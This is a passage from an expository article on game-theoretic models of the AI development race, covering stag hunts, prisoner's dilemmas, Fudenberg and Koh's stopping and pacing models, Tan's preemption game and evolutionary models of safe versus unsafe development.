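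Fear of losing also raises the confidence a developer needs in its rival's restraint. If the developer lost 5 instead of 1 from a rival's victory, the threshold would still be 10 per cent, but at a p of 20 per cent the developer would need to be 71 per cent sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 44. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024), who also think the race is a stag hunt, describe a case in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. Since it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it builds. Ash's worry about losing is a good argument that restraint is hard to reach, but it doesn't make restraint irrational once each side is confident that the other will hold back.

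### Earlier arguments for the same view

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reached a similar conclusion through three games. In the first, an ordinary arms race, building weapons lowers a player's payoff by 1 but lets a lone builder take 10 from its rival, so both build. In the second, any building destroys everyone, so nobody has a reason to build. In the third, building has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everyone, which lowers each player's payoff by 10. If they survive, a lone builder takes 10 from its rival as before. The expected payoff is −1 for building alone, −6 for building when the rival also builds, and −10 for holding back when the rival builds, so each player does best by matching the other's choice.

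Grace's numbers, which she says she made up, favor restraint less than they appear to. A player must be 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice, even though building has an even chance of ending in disaster, because disaster in her game is no worse than being robbed by a rival. The loss from disaster is also no larger than the prize, so the two cancel out for a lone builder, and only the cost of building makes restraint better.

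Grace's more detailed model allows for research that makes everyone's AI safer. In one setting, an AI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival spends everything on speed, and half of a developer's safety work also benefits the rival. The developer should put all its effort into safety, even though this leaves it no chance of winning, because its work takes the rival halfway to complete safety. This result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace reports a conversation in which a friend doubted that it would.

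In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace answers the natural objection that AI companies are plainly racing. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Their hurry doesn't show that hurrying is in any city's interest. It also doesn't show which game the cities are in, since joint racing is an equilibrium in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma.

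Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, are more cautious about the game's structure. They describe a race to the bottom on safety as having a single equilibrium, as a prisoner's dilemma does, and they call it an open question whether AI development will produce such a race. Their interest is in changing the payoffs until cooperation is rational. A company that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability q should cooperate if

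qa + (1 − q)b > qc + (1 − q)d.

Here a is the company's payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone, and d when both defect. Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive if q, a or b rises, or if c or d falls. For example, legal liability for accidents lowers c and d, and customers who pay more for safe products raise a and b. Askell and colleagues add that a company has more reason to trust its rival when it sees the rival's trust in it rise. A fall in one company's trust can likewise reduce the other's.

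Another argument for the stag hunt model is based on the kind of good AI is. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), an essay for *Fortune*, the philosophers Boris Babic and Brian Wong point out that one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it. For instance, anyone can run the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models. But a developer can also keep people from using its model, as OpenAI did with users in China. Babic and Wong say some economists call a situation with goods of this kind a stag hunt, and they see the "stag" in US–China relations as avoiding dangerous mistakes and sharing the gains from commerce.

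This argument is weaker than the one from doom. In a stag hunt, each player must prefer joint restraint to racing alone, but whether people can share a good doesn't determine how a player ranks the four outcomes. Two countries can use the same model while competing for market share or military superiority, which they can't both have. The essay is also about governments, so it provides little insight into companies that make their money by charging for access.

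### Do decision-makers have these payoffs?

Many people in AI put the risk near or above 10 per cent. Grace reported in Time in 2023 that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers in her survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, if people built human-level AI. The LessWrong post cites estimates of at least 10 per cent from Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis that it is "probably non-negligible".

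However, these are mostly estimates of how AI will turn out for the world, and a developer deciding whether to race needs to estimate the chance that it will lose control of its own system. Developers may think they are safer than their rivals. In *Time*, Grace compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person realises that sprinting could drown everybody, but sprints anyway, expecting to be more careful than another person in the crowd.

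Developers' confidence that they are safer than their rivals can change the game. Suppose that W is 1 and D is −9, and that each of two developers puts its own risk at 8 per cent and its rival's at 30. Each then expects 0.2 from racing alone, which is better than the 0 from joint restraint. If its rival races, it expects −1.6 from racing and −3.4 from stopping. Racing is therefore dominant for both, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, even if an outsider who puts both risks at 20 per cent can see it as a stag hunt.

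Readers of the LessWrong post questioned how heavily people weigh doom. One commenter suggested that winning could be as good as doom is bad, because the winner might direct the universe's resources towards its own values. The commenter doubted that real leaders reason this way, but pointed out that a leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. The author replied that governments don't take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might. The commenter expected leaders to start taking life extension and extinction seriously at about the same time.

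A company that cares only about profit has another reason to give doom less weight. Askell and colleagues note that companies may underweight catastrophes that would cost more than they could ever pay. A company worth 1 that would be worth 5 if it won has a W of 4 and a D of −1, so restraint is an equilibrium only if p is above 80 per cent. The company's leaders would also die in a catastrophe, and if they take their own deaths into account, the threshold could be far lower. Much of the disagreement about which game AI companies are in is over whether their leaders act for the company's profit or their own survival.

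The same commenter thought losing might not be so bad, since a winning rival would probably share most of the loser's values. The author agreed that this could matter when the risk is very low. If winning has a payoff of 1 and losing a payoff of only −0.5, both developers prefer joint racing to joint restraint when p is below about 2.7 per cent, so there is no dilemma.

### When the loser still matters

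Assuming that only the first AI matters makes racing look better. Another commenter on the post proposed a game in which a launch by anyone brings doom. The author replied that this fits the original model only when p is 1, but that restraint could become the only equilibrium at lower risks if a loser's AI could also cause doom.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose that D is −9, each AI has a 20 per cent chance of escaping control independently of the other, and either escape is fatal. Two racers then face a 36 per cent chance of doom and an expected payoff of −3.24. Stopping against a racer is still worth −2.6, so stopping is now the best choice whatever the rival does. The same is true whenever p, each AI's chance of escaping, is above about 11 per cent. But if the developers use such similar methods that their AIs either both fail or both work, the second racer adds no danger and the game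 is a stag hunt again.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between racing and pausing to make their AI completely safe. If a racing state wins, its AI has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to do so against a racer. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. When the winner takes everything, the states are evenly matched and luck plays a small part (a setting of 0.1 in the model), their formulas imply that a joint pause is an equilibrium once C is above about 1.6 and the only equilibrium once C is above about 8.9. The first threshold is low because each state has an even chance of winning safely when both pause, so it gains less by racing.

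If one state is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a laggard can gain by racing, the two no longer have the same interests. With C at 2, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard should race whatever the leader does. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". Reassuring the laggard that the leader has paused would therefore not stop it from racing.

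Askell and colleagues point out that AI development could be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no final victory, and that companies entering a market late often do better than the pioneers. If winning brings a smaller advantage, the threshold for restraint is lower. But a company with investors and debts loses money if it stops, even when its rivals stop too. If this loss is 0.5, the threshold in the original example rises from 10 to 15 per cent. A lasting market also gives companies time to respond to each other.

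### Assurance and penalties

As in RAND's game, verification alone can't produce restraint in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but penalties can. With W at 1, D at −9 and p at 5 per cent, a developer gains 0.5 by racing against a rival that has stopped. A penalty for racing above 0.5 therefore makes joint restraint an equilibrium, and one above 0.95 makes stopping best whatever the rival does. Repetition can have a similar effect if developers punish a rival's racing later, and Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may resemble a stag hunt for this reason.

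In a stag hunt, a developer mainly needs evidence of what its rival will do. Katzke and Futerman distinguish commitment, which changes a player's payoffs, from verification, which leaves payoffs unchanged but makes cheating visible. They think no realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival, so they favor verification. It need not be perfect, because the worse joint racing is compared with joint restraint, the less confidence each side needs that the other will hold back.

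Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about arms control for superintelligence because they expect superintelligence to require enormous data centres that satellites can see. They acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make a project easier to hide. They also assume that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, which would be hard if companies used the same large training runs for both.

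How reliable verification must be also depends on how large developers think the risk is. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and inspections leave each developer 60 per cent confident that the other is not racing. That is enough for a developer that puts the risk, p, at 20 per cent to stop racing. A developer that puts p at 12 per cent would keep racing, because it would need to be 81 per cent confident to stop.

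## Models in which developers watch and respond to each other

Unlike players in one-shot models, real developers can watch each other for years and change course, so a developer that holds back may affect what its rival does next. That can remove joint racing as an equilibrium, but only if developers see each other's moves quickly and believe their rivals will respond.

### Empty threats

Suppose two developers each plan to race until disaster strikes, even if the other stops. Against such a rival, stopping alone only loses money, so neither stops, and the two plans are a Nash equilibrium. But once the danger is high enough, a developer whose rival had stopped would want to stop too, so the plan to keep racing regardless is an empty threat. Such threats can be part of a Nash equilibrium because a plan doesn't have to make sense in situations that never arise.

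A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose plans remain best responses after every possible history, so no developer makes a threat it wouldn't want to carry out. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each plan depends only on the present state of the race, such as each developer's capability. Such a plan lets a developer respond to its rival's lead but not punish the rival for having broken a promise.

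### A ceiling on the race

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance their technologies at the same constant speed until they choose to stop. A firm that stops can't restart, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. It keeps earning from what it has built, but earns less as its rival pulls ahead. A disaster would end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has yet occurred, and it depends on the more advanced technology. The danger ends only when both firms have stopped.

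Suppose a firm is level with its rival and assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the rival will stay where it is. Developing for another instant raises all the firm's future profits by a small percentage but also risks losing them all. The firm should continue while its own progress raises its profits at a rate above λ, the rate of that risk, and stop when the two rates are equal. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms never develop past this "frozen-rival" point in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that they see each other stop immediately and that their rationality is common knowledge (each knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on).

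The proof works backwards. If one firm stops at the frozen-rival point, the other faces a frozen rival, so its best choice is to stop too. Each firm can therefore bring about a joint stop by stopping first. Carrying on is worth less than stopping even against a frozen rival, and a moving rival cannot make carrying on worth more, because it erodes the firm's profits and may prolong the danger. Both firms therefore stop, and joint racing is no longer an equilibrium.

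In one of the paper's examples, customers favor the more advanced firm, and a firm level with its rival can raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 by advancing. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and doubles about every 1.7 units of time. The ceiling is about 3.5 units, when the hazard rate reaches 0.8. If a lead won no customers, advancing would raise profits at a rate of only 0.3, and the firms would stop advancing after about 1.0 units.

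The ceiling limits the race but does not make it safe. With these numbers, the chance that disaster has already struck is about 22 per cent after 1.0 units and 78 per cent after 3.5. Fudenberg and Koh also show that firms never stop before a monopolist would, at about 1.9 units when customers favor the leader. Between the two limits, the outcome depends on how much a firm loses by falling behind. In some equilibria both firms stop together at the ceiling, and in others one stops early and its rival stops somewhat later, still below the ceiling.

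### When news of a stop arrives late

The proof fails if a firm can stop without its rival noticing. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

In an invented example that uses the paper's simplest profit function, a firm's profits grow at a rate α = 0.5 as it advances and shrink at a rate β = 0.3 as its rival advances. Firms discount future profits at a rate r = 0.25 a year, and λ is 1, so disaster comes after a year on average. Because λ is above α, the firms have already reached the ceiling, and each would stop if it knew the other had stopped.

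| What happens | Value to the firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 4.00 |
| Both race until disaster | 0.95 |
| The firm stops and its rival never finds out | 0.65 |

Joint racing is an equilibrium if the average delay is at least

(λ − α + β) / (rα),

or 6.4 years in this case. That is a long time when disaster is likely within a year or two. A joint stop is worth so much more than racing that a small chance of an answer before disaster is enough to make stopping first worthwhile. If λ is 0.6 instead of 1, the critical delay falls to 3.2 years.

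With shorter delays, every equilibrium in this version of the model ends with the firms stopping, but each firm would prefer the other to stop first, because the second to stop gains ground before it learns that the other has stopped. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. John Maynard Smith first analysed it in 1974 to explain conflicts between animals.

The contest is shorter when news arrives faster. If the average delay is a tenth of a year (about five weeks), stopping second is worth about 0.26 years of profit more than stopping first. Each year that both firms keep racing costs each of them about 3.2 years of profit, so a firm gains by holding out only if its rival is likely to stop within about a month. In general, Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms overshoot the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

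### When a rival may never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop once stopping was in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm may instead be a "crazy type" that never stops. This could describe a reckless company or one that sincerely believes its technology is safe.

Trust, in this version, is the probability that the rival is rational. It matters in two ways. If the firms expect to stop together at a known date, each is tempted to race on and wait for proof that the other really stopped. Stopping together is an equilibrium only if trust is high enough to overcome this temptation. If the firms have no such expectation, one of them must stop first and hope that the other follows, which requires a different level of trust. The formulas give these levels for the invented case, with λ at 1:

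| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16% | 38% |
| 1 year | 21% | 23% |
| 6 months | 30% | 16% |

With a two-year delay, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium if trust is below 16 per cent. Between 16 and 38 per cent, stopping immediately and racing for ever are both equilibria. Above 38 per cent, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm does better by stopping first when its rival would otherwise race on.

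Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner, but it undermines an agreement to stop together, because firms lose less by waiting for proof. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm even though a large one would help. At 20 per cent trust, for example, two rational firms could stop together if news took two years to arrive, but with a one-year delay every equilibrium would be a race to disaster. With a six-month delay, stopping first becomes worthwhile and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

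Fudenberg and Koh show that even in the region of high trust, two rational firms might both hold out for ever, with a probability that falls as trust rises. With a six-month delay, this probability is at most about 60 per cent when trust is 20 per cent, and at most 4 per cent when trust is 50 per cent. Disaster also happens if either firm is the kind that never stops. At 20 per cent trust, the chance that both firms are rational is only 4 per cent.

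The levels of trust required in the table are low because the danger is extreme. If λ is 0.6, firms with a two-year delay need 59 per cent trust to stop together and 71 per cent to stop first. As in the one-shot stag hunts, firms need more confidence in their rival when the danger is smaller.

### When firms can slow down instead of stopping

Irreversible stopping rules out the temporary pauses that AI companies discuss. Fudenberg and Koh remove this restriction in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms can pause, resume or choose any speed up to 1. The paper also changes the source of danger. Capabilities are harmless until the leading firm passes a safety threshold, which advances at speed g, between 0 and 1, through safety research and public institutions. Above the threshold there is a risk of disaster, which continues during a pause until safety catches up.

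Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. If they advance at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they stay safe and their profits grow at a rate g(α − β). If they race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they face a hazard rate λ, assumed here to be the same at any distance above the threshold. In multiples of current annual profit, the two courses are worth

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

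racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger. The discount rate r appears in both and drops out, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, pacing has the higher payoff once the hazard rate exceeds 0.1 a year, which is roughly a 10 per cent annual chance of disaster.

This compares two payoffs and doesn't by itself show what firms will do. For that, Fudenberg and Koh find the conditions under which each course is a Markov perfect equilibrium. With α at 0.5, β at 0.3 and g at 0.5, their cutoffs are:

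| Hazard rate | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.25 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff matches the comparison of payoffs because a firm at the threshold can always secure at least the value of joint racing by racing itself. If that is more than pacing is worth, no agreement to pace can hold. The upper cutoff concerns a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races. By slowing to speed g for a moment, the leader avoids the hazard λ for that moment but permanently gives up some capability, which lowers its profits at a rate (1 − g)α. When λ is larger, a brief slowdown pays even though the rival never slows, so permanent racing isn't an equilibrium. (When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective"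 hazard, the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

With these cutoffs, the firms are never in a prisoner's dilemma. At hazard rates below 0.1, both earn more if they race than if they pace, so the firms themselves have no problem to solve, although a disaster is certain eventually and may harm other people. Between 0.1 and 0.25, the game resembles a stag hunt. At a hazard rate of 0.2, with r still at 0.25, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit and racing only 4, but a firm does best to race if its rival will race regardless.

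Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because firms then gain less by racing instead of pacing. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can advance.

### Pausing for a rival to catch up

The strategy behind the pacing equilibrium also applies when one firm is ahead. The firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader chooses between keeping its lead and letting the follower close the gap. To let the follower catch up, a leader on the safety threshold moves at speed g, while a leader above the threshold pauses, sometimes after racing a little further. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, they pace together.

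The leader therefore gives up its lead for a safer future, which is profitable only if the follower will show restraint once it catches up. In one of the paper's examples, the follower always races. A leader that slows down until the follower catches up, and then races again, earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The follower has a reason to catch up quickly, because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow follower.

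The firms may also be too far above the threshold to wait. In the example with a hazard rate of 0.2, two evenly matched firms pause if safety will catch up within about two years, and race forever if it will take longer. A longer pause would expose them to too much risk before safety caught up. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to sustain early, before capabilities are far ahead of safety.

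Firms that can respond to the whole history of play can also sustain pacing with a grim trigger, in which both pace until either breaks away, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard is below the upper cutoff, this works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. For some parameter values, including those in the example, responding to history can also support a less safe equilibrium that both firms prefer to pacing, in which one develops dangerously while the other holds back and gets its turn later.

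### Hidden internal capabilities

A grim trigger works only if firms notice when a rival starts racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden capabilities, firms deploy what they have developed after a fixed lag, L, and profits and danger begin only at deployment. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − g)L, and keeps it even if the rival then races too.

How much secrecy pacing can survive depends on the danger. With the earlier values for profits, discounting and safety progress, the paper's formula gives these limits:

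| Hazard rate per year | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| 0.15 | 2.4 years |
| 0.20 | 5.9 years |
| Above 0.25 | No limit |

When the lag is longer than the limit, both firms would still do better by pacing, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Secrecy creates a dilemma that does not exist when capabilities are visible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by having outside evaluators work inside the company.

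In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder, because both firms are known to be rational and news serves only to expose a breach. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news can do harm because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. That suspicion gives the firm a reason to wait for proof, and faster news reduces what it loses by waiting. Openness can also do harm in the one-shot models, where nobody can respond to restraint.

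### When shared ruin deters nobody

A higher hazard makes restraint easier in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first released in December 2025) argues that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Tan models a preemption game, in which each player wants to move first, the reverse of a war of attrition.

Two states are close to deploying AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π its AGI is safe and worth V, of which the other state receives a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. The two payoffs are

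leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels, and leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

The condition doesn't depend on D. If π is 0.8, I is 1, D is 20 and the winner takes everything (S = 0), each state prefers to lead when V is above 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At a V of 3, the leader expects to lose 2.6, but it still deploys because it would expect to lose 4 as the follower. If D rises to 100, the lower limit stays at 1.25 and the upper limit rises to 26.25, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

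This result depends on the assumption that if one state doesn't deploy, the other will. Shared ruin alone can't explain it, because disaster also harms both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Tan compares leading with following, and both carry the same 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the harm from catastrophe cancels out. If neither state deployed, each would get 0, which is better than losing 2.6. With that option included, the game at a V of 3 is a stag hunt, and Tan's calculation applies only if the rival is certain to race. The harm from doom also cancels out in the LessWrong post's game if a developer assumes its rival will race.

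Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race has already begun, so the opponent will accelerate by default. But the firms in *Racing to Ruin* are also already racing when they decide whether to stop. They can reach a joint stop because a rational rival would see the first firm stop and respond. Whether Tan's conclusion applies to AI therefore depends on whether a rival would respond to restraint by holding back too or by trying to win.

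If states think they are safer than their rivals, D no longer cancels, and the result is worse. Suppose a state puts its own chance of producing safe AGI at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. With D at 20, preventing the rival from going first is worth 2, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if AGI had no economic value. Among states that trust themselves more than their rivals, those that fear catastrophe most therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

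Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a deposit that a state must post before deployment and loses if it deploys without safety certification. For the leader to wait as long as is best for both states together, its private liability would have to be 2D, which Tan accepts is impossible when D is the loss from global ruin. The second remedy is to share the prize. When D is 20, the follower's share would have to be at least 44 per cent. As D rises, the required share approaches one half, where going first has no advantage.

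Tan also doubts that monitoring alone can prevent a race. Early on, monitoring could reassure a leader that its rival is years away from deployment. Near the end, a developer that is behind could learn from monitoring that it is about to lose, and respond by deploying an unsafe system first.

### Waiting for others to take the risk

Competition can also make firms deploy too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare competing firms' deployment dates with those that would maximise their joint profits. A first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early. But firms can also learn from a rival's experience whether a technology is safe, so each may wait for another to deploy first, in which case too few firms enter the market.

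Choi and colleagues find that premature deployment becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike, even though a firm should learn more from a rival's experience when their systems are similar. They also find that competition can lead firms to deploy earlier than is socially efficient, even when the timing that maximises joint profits would suit society. Delay is not always evidence of caution, since a firm may be waiting for another firm to take the risk.

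### More firms, and other assumptions

Most of these results are for two players. Fudenberg and Koh extend the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* to any number of firms by repeating the backward argument that the last active firm would stop, so the last two would, and so on. In an appendix, they prove versions for many firms in which each active firm adds to the danger, or in which the danger persists after everyone stops. They don't extend their results on delayed news and trust beyond two firms, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has only two firms. Tan asserts that the catastrophe term still cancels with more players but leaves a formal treatment to later work.

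The ceiling also depends on the danger coming from building new systems, so that it ends when development does. If the danger comes from having the systems, it persists at the level of the most advanced technology, and a firm that stops only prevents it from rising further. In the example with a ceiling of 3.5 units, the version of the theorem for persistent danger sets no limit on the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* avoids this problem by assuming that safety will eventually catch up with a firm that pauses.

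The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know the hazard rate and agree about it. Suppose instead that one firm in the same example believed the hazard rate was half its true level. If its more cautious rival stopped at 3.5 units, the optimistic firm would see this and still continue until about 4.4. The cautious firm could no longer bring about a joint stop by stopping first, even with perfect monitoring and the optimistic firm reasoning correctly from its beliefs.

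All the firms in these two papers maximise profit. Executives who also want to survive, or to keep the technology out of a rival's hands, may behave differently, and these two motives have opposite effects.

Finally, several regions contain more than one equilibrium, and, as in the simple stag hunt, the theory has no rule for choosing among them. It doesn't explain how firms that already expect each other to race would come to expect anything else.

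## Evolutionary models: strategies that spread by imitation

In evolutionary models, each developer sees how well another is doing and sometimes copies its strategy, without forming expectations about its rivals. In a stag hunt, copying leads to either joint restraint or joint racing, and modelers can often calculate which. *To regulate or not* illustrates this with a race model that several later studies build on.

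### A race between two developers

Han and colleagues pair developers off in races of W rounds. As before, Safe costs c and has a speed of 1, while Unsafe is free and has a higher speed, s. The two developers share each round's benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds, but with probability p_fo someone catches an Unsafe developer, which then earns nothing that round. A developer's payoff for one round is:

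- Safe against Safe: b/2 − c
- Safe against Unsafe: (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c
- Unsafe against Safe: (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1)
- Unsafe against Unsafe: (1 − p_fo²)b/2

The first developer to finish also wins the prize B, and the two split it if they finish together. A developer that plays Unsafe throughout has a private risk, p_r, of losing everything.

Han and colleagues compare strategies by their average payoff per round over a whole race. The last column below uses b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, B = 10,000, W = 100, p_fo = 0 (no monitoring) and p_r = 0.6. The letter π stands for the round payoffs listed above.

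| Developer | Rival | Average payoff per round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | B/2W + π(Safe, Safe) | 51.0 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | π(Safe, Unsafe) | 0.6 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + π(Unsafe, Safe)) | 61.0 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + π(Unsafe, Unsafe)) | 30.8 |

The example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever its rival chooses, but both get 51 if they both choose Safe and only 30.8 if they both choose Unsafe.

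A third strategy, conditional safety, plays Safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous action. Such reciprocity supports cooperation in many repeated games but achieves little in a short race. A conditionally safe developer falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so an Unsafe rival still takes the whole prize. In the example, conditional safety earns 2.0 against Always Unsafe instead of 0.6, and the Unsafe developer still earns 60.8. Han, Pereira and colleagues confirm in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020) that adding the strategy doesn't make short races safer, and turn to rewards and penalties instead.

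### How a strategy spreads

The population has Z developers, 100 in the main example. Each developer has a strategy, and a developer's "fitness" is its average payoff against all the others. With the payoffs above, if half the population is Always Safe and half is Always Unsafe, a Safe developer has a fitness of about 25.5 and an Unsafe one about 46.0.

Every so often, one developer compares its fitness with that of another, chosen at random. It adopts the other's strategy with probability

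1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_other − f_own))),

where f is fitness and β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at very high values a developer always copies anyone who earns more. With β at 0.1, a Safe developer that looks at an Unsafe one in the half-and-half population copies it 89 per cent of the time. An Unsafe developer that looks at a Safe one copies it 11 per cent of the time.

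If developers only copied each other, they would all eventually use the same strategy and never change again. The model therefore includes mutation, in which a developer occasionally tries a random strategy. Han and colleagues assume that mutations are so rare that each new strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next one appears. The population then spends nearly all its time in uniform states, such as all Safe or all Unsafe, and jumps between them. The model's output is the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each state over a very long run.

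The probability that a single mutant takes over determines how often these jumps happen. If payoffs made no difference, it would be 1/Z, or 1 per cent here. A strategy is risk-dominant in this setting if it is more likely to take over a population of the other strategy than the reverse. In a large population, this is the same as doing better against a rival equally likely to play either. Safe is risk-dominant when

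π(Safe, Safe) + π(Safe, Unsafe) > π(Unsafe, Safe) + π(Unsafe, Unsafe),

where π now stands for average payoffs over the whole race.

### The regions of a short race

In a short race the prize is so large that b and c hardly matter. If B/2W, a Safe developer's half of the prize per round, counts as 1, the four payoffs become simple:

| | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
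| **Unsafe** | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

Both developers do better when both play Safe than when both race if 1 > s(1 − p_r), which means p_r > 1 − 1/s. Safe is risk-dominant if 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), which means p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these cutoffs are 0.33 and 0.78.

Han and colleagues use the two cutoffs to divide short races into three zones. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, Unsafe play spreads and developers earn more from it. In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, Unsafe play spreads although everyone would earn more if all played Safe. In the compliance zone, above 0.78, Safe play spreads without regulation. They conclude that regulation to enforce safety is useful only in the dilemma zone, and that it would lower developers' earnings in the innovation zone. A larger speed advantage raises both cutoffs, to 0.67 and 0.89 if s is 3.

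The same payoffs give a third cutoff, which separates two games inside the dilemma zone. Safe is a best response to a Safe rival if 1 > 2s(1 − p_r), which is equivalent to p_r > 1 − 1/(2s). This cutoff is about 0.67 when s is 1.5.

| Private risk p_r | Nash equilibria | Better for both developers | What imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Joint racing | Joint racing | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Joint racing | Joint safety | Unsafe |
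| 0.67 to 0.78 | Joint racing and joint safety | Joint safety | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Joint racing and joint safety | Joint safety | Safe |

Below 0.67, Unsafe is dominant, and imitation adds nothing to the Nash prediction. Above 0.67, the game is a stag hunt, and Safe earns more than Unsafe only if enough of the population already plays it. The share needed is

s(1 − p_r) / (1 − s(1 − p_r)),

or 82 per cent when p_r is 0.7 and 18 per cent when p_r is 0.9. It passes 50 per cent at 0.78, so the risk-dominant strategy is also the one that tends to win from an even start.

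The starting point can matter for a very long time. When p_r is 0.9, the stationary distribution is almost entirely Safe. But if everyone starts Unsafe, with the values above and β at 0.1, a lone Safe developer's strategy has only about a 1 in 6,600 chance of spreading to the whole population, because that developer earns 0.6 while the others earn 7.7 or more. Thousands of switches to Safe would therefore die out before one spread to everyone. Even in the compliance zone, an industry that already races could keep racing beyond any practical time horizon.

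### What the cutoffs depend on

Because payoffs are averages per round, finishing early raises them even when both developers finish together. Averaging makes sense if a developer can start another race immediately or strongly prefers to get the money sooner. If developers cared about their total payoff for the race instead, s would drop out of the short-race formulas, the three cutoffs would fall to about 0, 0.5 and 0.67, and the innovation zone would almost disappear. The claim that everyone gains from fast, unsafe development at low risk therefore depends mostly on how much developers value speed.

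The cutoffs also depend on the assumption that the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that existing evolutionary models of AI development focus on winner-takes-all races, although some markets reward cooperation. In an invented variation, a Safe developer that loses to an Unsafe one still gets a fifth of the prize. The cutoff for Safe to be risk-dominant then falls from 0.78 to about 0.59, which removes much of the dilemma zone.

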